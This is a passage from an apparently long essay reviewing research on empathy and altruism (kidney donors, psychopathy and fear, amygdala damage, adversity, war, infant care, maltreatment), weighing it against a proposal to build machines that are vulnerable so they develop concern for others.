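After the request to empathise, controls no longer differed from donors in their response to the stranger's pain, much as the Dutch patients with psychopathy had almost stopped differing from their controls. Donors and controls still differed in their response to her fear, and the researchers conclude that donors are both more able and more inclined to empathise with fear. That may be right, but the difference was now in the cingulate cortex rather than the insula, so the finding is not quite the same. Both papers also rely on the same 25 donors, so the second doesn't replicate the first.

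The participants' own ratings are at least as informative as the scans. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Donors | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure needed for "slightly intense" pain (psi) | 40.0 | 26.5 |
| Own fear while waiting | 3.36 | 3.65 |
| Stranger's fear while waiting | 3.48 | 3.92 |
| Stranger's pain, before the request to empathise | 4.08 | 3.93 |

The only significant difference was that donors needed about 50% more pressure to feel the same pain, which is the opposite of what Degree would predict. The method wasn't designed to compare people's sensitivity, and the donors had all been through surgery, so the difference may mean little. Still, the donors were no more afraid for themselves than the controls were. Jarrett (2018), in *Super altruists (who’ve donated a kidney to a stranger) show heightened empathic brain activity*, adds that the two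 groups' brains responded about equally, on average, when the participants themselves were in pain or under threat.

In the coupling formula, donors seem to have an ordinary drive of their own and a larger w. This supports the view that sharing a stranger's distress leads people to help, but it is not evidence that people who are more easily frightened or hurt share more of that distress.

Jarrett also points out that controls rated themselves just as empathic as donors did, so an empathy questionnaire would have missed the difference. But donors felt closer to the stranger, and this seemed to explain some of the overlap in their brain activity. That fits Cialdini's view that people help because they feel a sense of oneness with the other person.

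### How much a distant person counts

Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns*, studied a much larger sample. They compared 207 controls with 347 people who had donated a kidney, liver tissue or bone marrow, rescued someone at great risk to themselves, or done humanitarian aid work. Some of the participants imagined a list of the 100 people closest to them and chose between keeping money and giving it up for someone on the list. Generosity in this task usually falls with distance according to

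v = V₀ / (1 + k × N)

where v is the sum a person would give up for someone at position N on the list, V₀ is the sum before any reduction for distance, and k sets how fast generosity falls. If k is 0.05, a person would give up only a sixth of V₀ for number 100, who is little more than a familiar face. People who had given a kidney to a stranger had a k about a quarter as large as the controls', though the margin of error runs from about a tenth to two-thirds. With k at a quarter of 0.05, number 100 would get 44 per cent of V₀.

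Four of the six groups, including both kinds of kidney donor, also reported less personal distress in emergencies. This seems to conflict with the scans, which suggested that donors share more of a stranger's distress. Donors may share it without being overwhelmed, and so have less reason to escape. Or perhaps people who have rescued a stranger from danger tend to describe themselves as calm. Rhoads and colleagues also measured risk-taking and risk perception, but no more than three groups differed from controls on either, so the altruists were not consistently more cautious or more daring than other people.

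Rhoads and Marsh later scanned donors while they made generous or selfish choices. Georgetown University's *The Neuroscience Behind Superhuman Acts of Generosity* reports that activity in several brain regions, including the amygdala, reflected how much people valued others' welfare. This activity differed less between close and distant people in donors than in other people. Donors seem to care more about strangers to begin with, whereas some researchers had supposed that helping a stranger requires suppressing a selfish urge. The team also gave ordinary adults online training in loving-kindness meditation, which is similar to Singer's compassion training, but it did not make them more generous.

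Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022), in *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, found that 61 donors were more concerned about harm than 58 controls were. The donors were not more concerned about the other moral principles on the questionnaire, and the two groups' basic values were much the same.

### Whether people with psychopathy lack fear

The evidence at the callous end of the continuum is older and more disputed. In 1957 David Lykken sounded a buzzer before giving people electric shocks, and found that those with psychopathy sweated less while they waited for the shock. He concluded that they were born with less fear. But sweating is an automatic response, so a person who doesn't sweat may still be afraid.

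Sylco Hoppenbrouwers, Erik Bulten and Inti Brazil separated threat detection from the conscious experience of fear in a 2016 review and meta-analysis. They found that psychopathic people have trouble detecting threats, but found little evidence that they consciously experience less fear (Medical Xpress, 2016). This weakens the simplest version of Marsh's account, in which psychopathic people can't empathise with fear because they hardly feel it. She could reply that the automatic response matters more for empathy than the conscious feeling.

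According to a newer theory, the fear enjoyment hypothesis, people with psychopathic traits feel fear and enjoy it. *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal* (Schneider, Hofmann and Mokros, 2025) tested this idea on 211 people from the general population. Those with more cold and manipulative traits rated frightening pictures more positively (r = 0.37) and responded slightly faster when told to approach them (r = −0.20 with reaction time). "Enjoy" may be too strong, though, because the average rating of the frightening pictures was 1.78 out of 7.

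The same team then showed 119 adults frightening video clips. *People with psychopathic traits don't lack fear* (Setionago, 2026) reports that people with stronger psychopathic traits had larger increases in heart rate, which is hard to reconcile with Lykken's theory. A faster heart rate was associated with a more positive rating of the clip among people high in the core traits, but with a more negative rating among those low in them. Most participants were women and none came from a prison or clinic, so people with marked psychopathy may respond differently.

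If people with these traits do enjoy fear, defenders of self-simulation can explain the boy with the fake grenade in another way. A child who finds it exciting to be frightened, and assumes others feel the same, might not see why they would mind. But the boy meant to terrify people, so he probably knew they wouldn't enjoy it. The enjoyment theory also suggests that a machine would need to find threats to itself unpleasant, not just detect them. Otherwise, its model of a frightened person would leave out what makes fear bad.

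Researchers also disagree about whether the amygdala is underactive in psychopathy. Deming and Koenigs (2020), in *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy*, combined 25 brain-imaging studies and found no sign that it is. If anything, the right amygdala was more active. But they had to leave out 68 studies that looked only at regions chosen in advance, and many reports of an underactive amygdala came from such studies. An earlier meta-analysis that used a different method had found reduced activity in the right amygdala.

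People with psychopathy may still have particular difficulty with other people's fear. In *Psychopathy is associated with fear-specific reductions in neural activity during affective perspective-taking* (2020), Deming, Dargis and colleagues showed 94 male prisoners pictures of two people, one with a hidden face, and asked which expression would fit that face. Men with higher psychopathy scores made more mistakes about fear, happiness and sadness, but their brain responses were weaker only when the hidden emotion was fear. The regions with weaker responses included the left anterior insula, where kidney donors had stood out, but not the amygdala.

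### People with a damaged amygdala

A woman known as SM has Urbach–Wiethe disease, a rare disorder that has damaged her amygdala on both sides. She feels almost no fear, though *The Amygdala and Politics* notes that emotions such as happiness and anger are largely preserved in her condition. She still shows concern for others, which would be unexpected if concern depended on fear. *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) recounts that she gave her only winter coat to a freezing stranger while she was living in poverty, and walked several miles through a severe thunderstorm to comfort a friend.

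SM is one person, and her lack of fear may explain both stories even if she isn't unusually kind. Most people would hesitate to approach a stranger or walk through a thunderstorm, even for a friend. Someone who isn't afraid needs less concern to do the same, but SM needed some and evidently had it. She can still feel cold, so she doesn't refute Necessity, but she is strong evidence that people can care about others without much fear of their own.

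Scheffer and colleagues also compared 21 patients who had damage to one amygdala with 22 patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 24 healthy people. On each of 40 trials, participants chose either to share the feelings of a child in a photograph or to describe the child's appearance. Patients with amygdala damage chose to share the feelings 43 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the other patients and 52 per cent for healthy people, but these differences were not significant. Patients with amygdala damage found sharing the child's feelings less unpleasant than the other two groups did. The groups did not differ significantly on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits, although several participants did not return it.

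The study could reliably detect only a large difference between the groups, and patients with one healthy amygdala may still feel plenty of fear. On average, the patients were 48 years old and the damage had occurred 11 years earlier, so most had probably grown up with both amygdalas intact. Marsh's account concerns people whose amygdala has worked differently since childhood. An adult who has already learned to care about others might continue to do so after the damage.

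The best evidence for Marsh's view comes from people with Urbach–Wiethe disease whose damage is limited to one part of the amygdala, the basolateral amygdala. Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025), in *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, asked five of them to share money with people they knew to varying degrees. They gave less than the 16 controls did, and their giving fell more steeply with social distance, the reverse of the pattern in kidney donors. Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity* explains that most remained willing to help the people closest to them, and only one was ungenerous to everyone.

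The results from these five people suggest that the amygdala helps extend concern to distant people, but they don't suggest that it does so by producing fear. Differences in empathy didn't explain how much these people gave. An earlier experiment, *Generous economic investments after basolateral amygdala damage* (2013), found that people with this kind of damage invested generously in others without expecting higher returns, so the damage doesn't always make people less generous. In Nautilus' *How Your Brain Decides What Matters*, the psychologist Elizabeth Phelps describes the amygdala as part of how the brain detects what we care about, not just a switch for fear. On that view, a donor's larger amygdala might have more to do with how much strangers matter to her than with how easily she is frightened.

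The amygdala also isn't necessary for recognising every sign of fear. Bach, Hurlemann and Dolan (2013), in *Unimpaired discrimination of fearful prosody after amygdala lesion*, tested twins with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain and found that they recognised fear in a voice as well as other people.

### Volunteers, and people in danger

All the donor studies described here come from Marsh's laboratory, and all of them tested people who had already donated. Donating may itself have changed them. Meeting a grateful recipient or being called a hero might make someone pay more attention to strangers' distress and change how her brain responds to it. To rule this out, researchers would have to scan a large number of people before any of them thought of donating, then wait for some of them to donate. That would take a long time, because there are fewer than 350 donations a year.

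The donors also volunteered for both surgery and research. Marsh recruited enough of them within days of advertising, so they may be unusually keen to help scientists as well as patients. In the study of felt and observed pain, donors came from all over North America and controls from around Washington. The researchers also excluded from the control group anyone interested in learning about becoming a living donor. This exclusion makes the two groups easier to tell apart, but it exaggerates how different donors are from people in general.

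The findings about donors, even if they all hold up, concern sensitivity to other people's fear, whereas the proposal for machines starts from vulnerability. The two can occur separately, since a person who is safe can be highly sensitive to fear, and SM can be in great danger without feeling afraid. Donors are not known to be more vulnerable than other people, at least before they give up a kidney, and they may well be less so because transplant programmes select them partly for good health. An engineer who copied what seems special about donors would make a machine respond to a stranger's danger much as it responds to its own, and would have no reason to put the machine in more danger.

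Some donors connect their decision with harm they have suffered. Harold Mintz, who gave a kidney to a stranger in 2000, lost his father at an early age, and Georgetown University lists this among the events that led him to donate. If losses like his make people more generous, Degree could still be true of the harm people have suffered, even though it doesn't seem to be true of how easily they are frightened.

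## Adults who have been through hardship

Harold Mintz's loss was in the past when he gave away a kidney. Remembering need seems to affect concern for others differently than being in need now.

### Altruism born of suffering

In *Altruism Born of Suffering* (2008), Ervin Staub and Johanna Vollhardt argued that some victims become caring because of what happened to them, and not just in spite of it. They proposed this as an exception to the general view among psychologists that kindness grows out of good experiences, while violence and adversity tend to produce more violence.

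Vollhardt, in *Altruism born of suffering and prosocial behavior following adverse life events*, then set out how this might happen, and Rohner, Salas Castillo and colleagues (2022) summarise the model in *Childhood adversity and later life prosocial behavior*. Helping can be a way of coping, as when a widow volunteers at a hospice and finds it takes her mind off her grief or gives it some meaning. It can be a response to the situation or to social norms, as when a flood leaves a whole street in need of help. It can also come from empathy with people in similar trouble. Whether the person then helps also depends on conditions such as awareness of injustice, the ability to manage emotions, and support from others.

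These conditions weaken the theory as support for Degree. Two people can go through the same flood, and the one with good friends may come out wanting to help while the other doesn't. The friends are then part of the reason that person wants to help. The conditions also make the theory hard to refute, since its defenders can always say that an embittered victim lacked one of them.

Rohner and colleagues interviewed 29 Irish adults aged 50 or over who had suffered abuse or neglect as children. Many described feeling more empathy for others, but some of those abused within their families also described compassion fatigue. The study had no comparison group. *Childhood predictors of charitable giving and helping across 22 countries* reports that some larger studies have linked childhood adversity to more prosocial behaviour, some to less, and some have found no link.

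*Inclusive altruism born of suffering* (Vollhardt and Staub, 2011) compared people who had suffered with people who hadn't. Those who had suffered were more willing to help disadvantaged people outside their own group, both by volunteering long-term and by giving aid after a disaster. People who had been through a natural disaster had the most favourable attitudes towards helping tsunami victims. Self-simulation would predict this, since they had their own memories of a disaster to draw on.

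In the second study, empathy and a weaker preference for one's own group statistically accounted for the link between suffering and helping, while personal distress did not. So these people seem unlike the students in Batson's experiments who helped only when they couldn't leave. The result is also encouraging for Reach, because the victims were outsiders. But it is correlational, and people who were already open to outsiders may differ from others in what they count as suffering.

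### Severe adversity and recent adversity

Lim and DeSteno (2016), in *Suffering and Compassion*, measured hardship in more detail. They asked 224 Americans online about illness, violence, bereavement, relationships, social stress and disasters, and scored how severe, frequent and recent these events had been. People with more severe adversity described themselves as more compassionate (β = 0.36), so someone one standard deviation above average in severity would score about a third of a standard deviation above average in compassion. Frequency and recency did not predict compassion.

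At the end, participants could give up to $1 of their $1.50 payment to the Red Cross. Those one standard deviation above average in compassion gave 25 cents more than those one standard deviation below. In Lim and DeSteno's model, adversity affects giving only through compassion. If that is right, a standard deviation of extra adversity would raise giving by about 0.36 × 12.5 cents, or 4.5 cents.

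The second study tested whether students would help someone who seemed to be in the next room. Each of 51 students watched as a man, actually an actor, was assigned 45 minutes of tedious puzzles. He said he felt ill and had a doctor's appointment, asked to come back another day, and then agreed to stay. The student could do some of his puzzles or leave by an exit where nobody would see. This setup is close to Batson's easy-escape condition. Sixteen students helped.

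More severe past adversity again predicted greater compassion (β = 0.51). Students whose compassion for the man was one standard deviation above average worked about four minutes longer on his behalf than those one standard deviation below. But compassion did not significantly predict whether a student helped at all (p = 0.083). The students answered the questions about adversity and empathy a day later, so the questions couldn't have prompted anyone to help. But students who had helped a sick stranger might well describe themselves as more compassionate the next day.

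Lim and DeSteno acknowledge that some third factor could explain their results, but they rule out reverse causation, arguing that compassion can't cause past adversity. Compassion can, however, raise an adversity score, because a tender-hearted man may take a friend's death harder than others would and so report a more severe loss. Self-reports are a problem in much of the field. Addiss, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Epidemiology of compassion*, reviewed 82 studies and found that 87 per cent relied at least partly on people's reports of their own compassion, while only 24 per cent measured behaviour.

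Lim and DeSteno report in a footnote that, in their online study, people whose adversity was more recent had less empathic concern (r = −0.19) and were less inclined to take another person's perspective (r = −0.18). They think people who are still in trouble are preoccupied with it. The correlations are weak, each accounting for less than 4 per cent of the variation between people. But they are especially relevant here because Damasio's group wants a machine that is permanently at risk, and a person with recent troubles resembles such a machine more than someone who got over them years ago. Sanyal's simulated agent also stopped helping when staying alive became harder.

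The timing may also explain why so many earlier studies link trauma to bad outcomes. Lim and DeSteno point out that researchers often recruit people within two years of the event, or from groups already known to be in distress. Such samples would miss any compassion that develops later. Their point is a fair defence of altruism born of suffering, but it implies that the suffering must be over, or at least under control, before it has any benefit.

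Lim and DeSteno later studied why people often feel no more compassion for many victims than for one. *How personal experience of adversity influences our feelings of compassion towards others* (Young, 2019) describes four experiments with almost 700 people. The researchers compared the third of participants who had faced the most adversity with the third who had faced the least, which makes the effect of adversity look larger than it is across the whole population. Participants saw pictures of either one child or eight children suffering in Darfur. The high-adversity group felt more compassion for eight children than for one, but the low-adversity group did not.

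People who had been through more also had more confidence that they could make a difference. Lim and DeSteno tested whether this confidence mattered by giving a new low-adversity group a sham test, then telling them that they were high in empathy and that such people are good at relieving others' pain. Their compassion for the eight children rose to the level of the high-adversity group. Hardship may therefore increase compassion partly by teaching people that they can cope. People can also learn this in other ways, and Lim and DeSteno suggest volunteering.

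### People who came through the same trouble

People who have been through a hardship such as divorce may feel more sympathy for others going through it. Earlier research partly supports this. For example, people who had acne when they were young felt more sympathy for a teenager with acne than other people did. Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015), in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, suspected that this sympathy would not extend to someone who failed to cope.

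The researchers began at a polar plunge in Chicago, where people jump into icy water in March. The 54 participants read about Pat, who signs up for a plunge, waits in the cold in his swimming trunks and goes home without getting in. The researchers randomly assigned them to read the story either before their own plunge or up to a week after it. On a scale from 1 to 7, compassion for Pat averaged 4.60 among those who read it before and 3.54 among those who read it after, while contempt averaged 1.90 and 2.98. But the people who read it before the plunge were about to jump into freezing water, so nerves may have made them unusually sympathetic.

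In the next study, researchers randomly assigned 135 students to three groups. Two of the groups took a test in which they memorised nine-digit numbers for 20 minutes. All the students read about an employee who became too tired to finish the same test. One group judged him while still tired from the test, another a week after taking it, and the third without having taken it.

A third study compared 227 people who were unemployed, had been in the past, or never had been. They read about a man who couldn't find a job and started selling drugs.

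| Average rating | Going through it now | Went through it before | Never went through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence of the tired employee (0–100) | 54.3 | 41.9 | 47.4 |
| Willingness to rehire him (1–7) | 4.98 | 4.36 | 4.71 |
| Compassion for the jobless man (1–7) | 5.15 | 4.36 | 4.78 |
| Difficulty of overcoming unemployment (1–7) | 5.48 | 4.60 | 5.01 |

The people who had come through the hardship were the harshest in both studies. But the researchers compared them with the other two groups combined, and much of the difference arises because people still going through the hardship were kinder. If the groups were of equal size, comparing only those who had come through it with those who had never faced it gives p-values of about 0.12, 0.08 and 0.07 for the first three rows. None of these differences is significant alone, though in all three the people who had come through it were harsher.

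Ruttan and colleagues attribute the harshness to what they call constrained memory. A woman who got over her divorce can remember that she was miserable, but she can't bring the misery back, and she knows that she managed. Together these make the divorce seem easier than it was, so she wonders why her colleague can't manage too. In the unemployment study, people who had found work again thought unemployment was easier to overcome, and this statistically accounted for part of their lower compassion. But the researchers measured only how hard unemployment seemed, not what people remembered of it.

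If the explanation is right, self-simulation has a weakness. Someone who models another person's distress on her own past will underestimate that person's distress once her own feelings have faded. A machine could avoid this weakness by keeping an exact record of how far its state had been from its target.

A fourth study, of 323 people, tested whether the harshness depends on the other person failing to cope. Everyone read one of three versions of a story about a schoolboy. In the first, other pupils bullied him until he attacked them and some bystanders. In the second, he endured the bullying, and in the third, he was just as violent as in the first, but out of grief for a dead sibling. Former victims of bullying had less compassion for the bullied boy who became violent than people who had never been bullied (4.89 against 5.43). They had slightly more compassion for the boy who endured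 it (5.98 against 5.68), but this difference was not significant, although their opinion of him was significantly more favourable. The two groups judged the grieving boy about the same.

Across the three stories combined, a history of being bullied made no difference to compassion. This is a problem for Degree, which predicts that former victims will care more in general, or at least more about other victims. Instead, their experience seems to have changed which victims they sympathised with.

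Most people don't expect this. When Ruttan and colleagues asked 112 people which of two teachers would punish the violent boy more leniently, 99 chose the one who had overcome bullying as a teenager.

The studies also have a survivorship problem, because the people with past experience of a hardship had mostly got through it, by finishing the memory test or finding another job. People who had not got through it might judge others less harshly. The 46 former victims of bullying who had fought back themselves were, if anything, more sympathetic to the violent boy, but there were too few of them to be sure.

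These results seem to conflict with Lim and DeSteno's footnote. People in the middle of an ordeal were the kindest judges here, but the footnote reported less empathic concern among people with recent adversity. However, Lim and DeSteno measured concern for people in general. The jobless participants were judging another jobless man, and rating him kindly required no sacrifice. Someone looking for work may feel a good deal for others in the same position and have little attention left for flood victims.

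### Cooperation after war

War causes hardship on a scale that no experiment could, and it affects some households much more than their neighbours. In *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016), Bauer, Blattman and colleagues reanalysed data from 16 studies and found that people who had experienced more violence tended to cooperate more afterwards. For example, researchers surveyed more than 10,000 households in Sierra Leone, which had a civil war from 1991 to 2002. People whose households had suffered directly were 6.5 percentage points more likely to attend community meetings than those whose households hadn't.

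Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that violence doesn't strike at random. Armed groups may attack leading families, who were already active in the community. The least cooperative victims may also be more likely to die or move away for good, which would make the remaining ones look more cooperative than victims as a whole. A study in northern Uganda dealt with these problems better than most. It used a list of young people drawn up before the war, traced the survivors and tried to allow for those who had died. Young people whom the rebels had abducted were more likely to vote and to become community leaders, but not to join local groups.

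A much larger analysis has since weakened the optimistic conclusion. *Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence* (Barceló, 2025) combined 172 studies from more than 50 countries and found no overall increase in altruism, trust or voting among people exposed to violence. They did take part in more social groups, but the effect was only 0.07 standard deviations and may be overestimated, because small studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

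People may join a group for protection, company or a share of foreign aid, so joining doesn't show that they care about its members. In Kosovo, one study found that violence reduced trust, while another found that it increased political participation (FREE Policy Briefs, 2025). Memory may also distort the results. Studies that asked people about their own exposure to violence often found larger effects than studies that used official records or similar sources, which Barceló takes as a sign of recall bias. A woman who goes to every village meeting will hear about the war there, and may remember more of what happened to her own family as a result.

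Experiments with real rewards are more informative about altruism, and some varied who would benefit. Eight years after the war in Sierra Leone, adults divided rewards between themselves and an anonymous person. Those who had experienced violence directly were 23 percentage points less likely to choose selfishly when the other person came from their own village. There was no comparable difference when the person came from a distant village.

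Researchers found the same pattern among children in Georgia six months after the 2008 war with Russia, with classmates in place of fellow villagers. They also found it among young street footballers in Sierra Leone, where players who had seen more violence gave more to teammates but no more to opponents, and received more yellow and red cards. In 2016, Bauer and colleagues called the preference for one's own group somewhat speculative because few studies had defined outsiders consistently. Barceló's analysis has since confirmed that exposure to violence strengthens this preference.

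Two recent studies used natural experiments, in which circumstances beyond people's control determine who is exposed to conflict. *Does War Foster Cooperation or Parochialism?* examined Turkish conscripts and found little sign that exposure made them more active in social or political life. In *The impact of exposure to armed conflict on altruistic and parochial preferences*, Kibris, Pickard and Uler let a representative sample make real donations. People exposed to conflict gave the same amount as others to members of their own group but less to outsiders, a difference the researchers traced to traumas suffered in the war.

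Vollhardt and Staub, by contrast, found goodwill towards tsunami victims. A tsunami has no perpetrators, and its victims pose no threat to anyone who wants to help them, whereas a stranger after a civil war may belong to the side that burned one's house down.

In Tajikistan's civil war of 1992–1997, neighbours often fought each other. More than a decade later, researchers paired 426 adults with anonymous people from their own villages in a game where players gain if they trust each other. Those who had experienced more violence trusted their partners less, especially where the opposing sides lived side by side. Yet the same people were more active in local groups, perhaps because they could choose whom they joined.

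## Early care and the growth of concern in children

Adults differ in how much hardship they have been through, but all newborns are about equally vulnerable. They can't feed themselves or get away from danger, and they will die within days if nobody looks after them. Vulnerability alone therefore can't explain why some children grow up more caring than others. Infants do differ in whether somebody comes when they cry. If children's concern for others depends on that, then having needs is not enough to produce it.

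### The first signs of concern

Psychologists long accepted Martin Hoffman's view that babies in their first year can catch other people's distress but can't yet feel concern for them. Newborns cry when they hear another newborn cry, and Hoffman thought they can't tell the other baby's distress from their own. On his theory, concern appears towards the middle of the second year, when children begin to recognise themselves in a mirror. This order would fit self-simulation, because the child would first feel distress herself and only later learn that it was someone else's.

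*Caring babies* (Davidov, Paz and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 165 infants from the Jerusalem area. At each visit, an experimenter pretended to have hurt her knee, the mother pretended to have hurt her finger with a toy, and the infant watched a video of a crying baby. For comparison, the mother read aloud from a science textbook and the infant watched a video of a baby babbling. Raters scored the infant's concern from 0 to 3, using signs such as a furrowed brow or leaning towards the victim, and also scored how upset the infant became.

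| Age | Concern, someone in distress | Concern, nobody in distress | Infant upset, someone in distress | Infant upset, nobody in distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 6 months | 1.02 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Even the youngest infants showed more concern when someone seemed to be hurt, but they were no more upset than usual. Concern grew slowly, reaching a score of 1.29 at 18 months. Helping and comforting appeared later but increased faster. No infant tried to help or comfort anyone at 6 months, but 14 per cent did at 12 months and 41 per cent at 18 months. Infants who had shown more empathy in their first six months were more likely to try to help at 18 months.

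If the raters were right, concern doesn't grow out of an earlier stage of pure distress. But a score of 0.64 means that most three-month-olds showed very little concern, and a baby who frowns at a moaning stranger may only be puzzled. More than two-thirds of the three-month-olds also smiled at some point while somebody was in distress. To check that raters weren't just seeing what they expected, the team had a rater score the six-month-olds without sound and without knowing what the infants were watching. That rater still gave much higher scores when somebody was in distress, which shows that the infants reacted differently to distress but doesn't show that they cared.

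Davidov, Roth-Hanania and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy development from birth to three*, describe the debate as still open. Attempts to comfort someone are harder to mistake for curiosity, and *Early empathy development* reports that a few infants made them at nine months, both in Uganda and in the UK. Neuroscience News' *Empathy Begins in Infancy* summarises a rival view, that children show concern by 18 months and learn it from adults who respond sensitively to their needs. Concern that starts early wouldn't refute this view, because a three-month-old has already been fed hundreds of times when hungry.

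### What twins have in common

Some of the differences between children are genetic. Researchers estimate how much by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes on which people differ. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, a simple estimate is

heritability = 2 × (r identical − r fraternal)

shared environment = 2 × r fraternal − r identical

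where r is the correlation between twins, and "shared environment" means whatever in their upbringing makes twins alike. In *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood*, parents rated their twins' empathy, and the ratings correlated at 0.75 for identical twins and 0.42 for fraternal ones. The formulas give a heritability of 0.66 and a shared environment of 0.09. The researchers' fuller model put them at 0.59 and 0.15.

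Parents may exaggerate how alike identical twins are, and other estimates of genetic influence are lower. A meta-analysis cited in *Dopamine D4 receptor polymorphism and sex interact to predict children’s affective knowledge* attributes 35 per cent of the variation in empathy to genes and almost none to the shared environment. The remaining 63 per cent comes from experiences twins don't share and from measurement error. *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy* analysed the DNA of 46,861 people and found that common genetic variants explained about 11 per cent of the variation, though this method misses the effects of rare variants.

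Schapira, Elfenbein and colleagues (2019), in *Shared Environment Effects on Children's Emotion Recognition*, tested how well 344 seven-year-old twins recognised emotions in faces and voices. Identical twins were no more alike than fraternal ones, which suggests that something in the home mattered more than genes for this skill.

The tiny effect of the shared environment on empathy is a problem for the view that children become caring because their parents cared for them, since kind parents should make both twins kinder. One reply is that parents can treat twins differently, and the method counts any effect of that as unshared. A better reply is that nearly all the families in twin studies look after their babies. If every child in a study gets enough to eat, food will explain little of the difference in their heights, even though children need food to grow. To find out what care does, researchers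 need to study children who went without it.

### Comfort and security

According to the psychiatrist John Bowlby's attachment theory, infants become attached to the people who look after them. Those who can count on being comforted are securely attached, while others may become clingy or stop seeking comfort. Bowlby thought that children who lost their caregivers could grow up "affectionless". *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* (Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis that linked insecure attachment to callous-unemotional traits. These traits include a lack of guilt, empathy and concern for others, and are the childhood counterpart of the emotional coldness in psychopathy. They could also contribute to insecure attachment, since a callous child is hard to get close to.

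Mario Mikulincer and Phillip Shaver tested whether security increases compassion by making adults feel more secure for a few minutes. In 2005, they and their colleagues published five experiments that they ran in both Israel and the United States. In one, participants watched a young woman go through a series of unpleasant tasks, such as touching a tarantula, and could offer to take her place. Beforehand, the researchers flashed a name on a screen too briefly for participants to read. Participants felt more compassion and were more willing to take her place when the name was that of someone they relied on for comfort.

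In five experiments, reminding people that somebody would look after them made them more helpful, which we would not expect if greater need led to greater care. However, other laboratories have failed to replicate many well-known experiments with primes of this sort, so this is weaker evidence than five consistent results would normally be. The experiments also tested a passing mood in adults, so they provide little evidence about how concern develops.

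Observations of infants suggest that a caregiver's response to distress matters for the growth of concern. Orlitsky, Davidov and colleagues (2025), in *Which Aspects of Parenting Predict the Development of Empathic Concern During Infancy?*, followed 165 Israeli infants from 3 to 18 months. They separately measured how mothers responded when the infant was distressed, how they responded at other times, and how affectionate they were. Only the response to distress predicted later concern once the researchers accounted for the other two measures and how empathic the infant already was. *Maternal sensitivity to distress, attachment and the development of callous unemotional traits* cites a similar result for children aged six to eight, whose empathy was related to their mothers' sensitivity to distress but not to their mothers' warmth.

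Early care could plausibly increase a child's concern for others in two ways. A child whose mother comforts her sees how one person looks after another, and can copy it. She also learns that distress passes, so someone else's crying is less likely to overwhelm her and make her want only to get away. An inherited tendency could also explain the link, because a mother who responds quickly to distress may pass on the genes that incline her to do so.

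Damasio's group can reasonably reply that nobody can comfort a baby who is never distressed, so the kind of care that seems to matter requires an infant with needs. That would save a version of Necessity, but the infant's needs would only give somebody else the opportunity to teach concern. An infant with the same needs and nobody to meet them wouldn't learn concern.

### Children who suffered abuse or neglect

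*Association between childhood maltreatment and empathy* (Meng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) combined 46 studies of 23,039 people and found that those who reported more maltreatment had less empathic concern (r = −0.148) and more empathic, or personal, distress (r = 0.153). This combination should make them keener to leave than to help. Degree predicts instead that children who were hurt or went hungry should become more concerned about others than those who were safe and well fed.

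These correlations are weak. Maltreatment accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in concern, and all but one of the studies measured everything at a single point in time.

Todorov, Devine and De Brito (2023), in *Association between childhood maltreatment and callous-unemotional traits in youth*, combined 29 studies of 9,894 children and adolescents and found that those who had suffered more maltreatment were somewhat more callous (r = 0.19). The table shows their results for each kind of maltreatment alongside those of Meng's team.

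| Kind of maltreatment | Correlation with empathy | Correlation with callous-unemotional traits |
|---|---|---|
| Physical abuse | 0.005 (not significant) | 0.17 |
| Emotional abuse | −0.051 (not significant) | 0.22 |
| Sexual abuse | −0.058 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Physical neglect | −0.095 | 0.23 |
| Emotional neglect | −0.128 | 0.21 |

In the empathy column, neglect is linked to lower empathy, but physical abuse is not. Neglect may therefore do more harm to children's concern for others, but this is only a reasonable guess, because Todorov and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. The figures also pool all the components of empathy, including personal distress. If physical abuse lowered concern and raised distress, the two effects could cancel out.

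Neither column supports Degree. Physical neglect leaves a child hungry or cold, and physical abuse gives her first-hand knowledge of pain, yet children who experienced more of either were not significantly more empathic or less callous in any row. The adults Lim and DeSteno studied were more compassionate after severe adversity, but they had mostly been asked about other kinds, such as illness, bereavement and disasters, which can happen to children whose parents take good care of them.

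The most recent meta-analysis, Zhong and Chan's *Child maltreatment increases the risk for callous-unemotional traits* (2025), found a similar overall correlation of 0.183 across 37 studies and 26,010 people. The correlation was stronger in the general community (0.243) than in clinical samples (0.073), whereas Todorov and colleagues had found it stronger in clinics and prisons. Zhong and Chan may be more accurate on this point, because only five of Todorov's 29 studies used community or mixed samples.

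The wider literature on early adversity is less consistent. *Early Life Adversity and Empathy* (Kahhale, Byrd and Hanson, 2025) reviewed 43 articles. Fifteen linked adversity to more empathy, 19 to less and 12 to neither, so some articles were evidently counted more than once. Young people who had faced adversity tended to share others' feelings more but understand them less, while adults tended to report more personal distress. Few of the studies looked at deprivation. One that did, *Exploring the Role of Empathy* (Kahhale, Zaki and Hanson, 2024), asked 165 adults about threat, deprivation and unpredictability in childhood. None of the three was directly related to empathy, measured either by people's descriptions of their own empathy or by how well they tracked a storyteller's feelings from moment to moment.

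Even a strong correlation could mislead, because parents give their children both genes and a home. A callous father may neglect his son and also pass on the genes that made him callous, and the son would then be cold even if the neglect had no effect. Children also affect their parents. A boy who shows no remorse is likely to wear out whoever is raising him, and they may treat him worse as a result.

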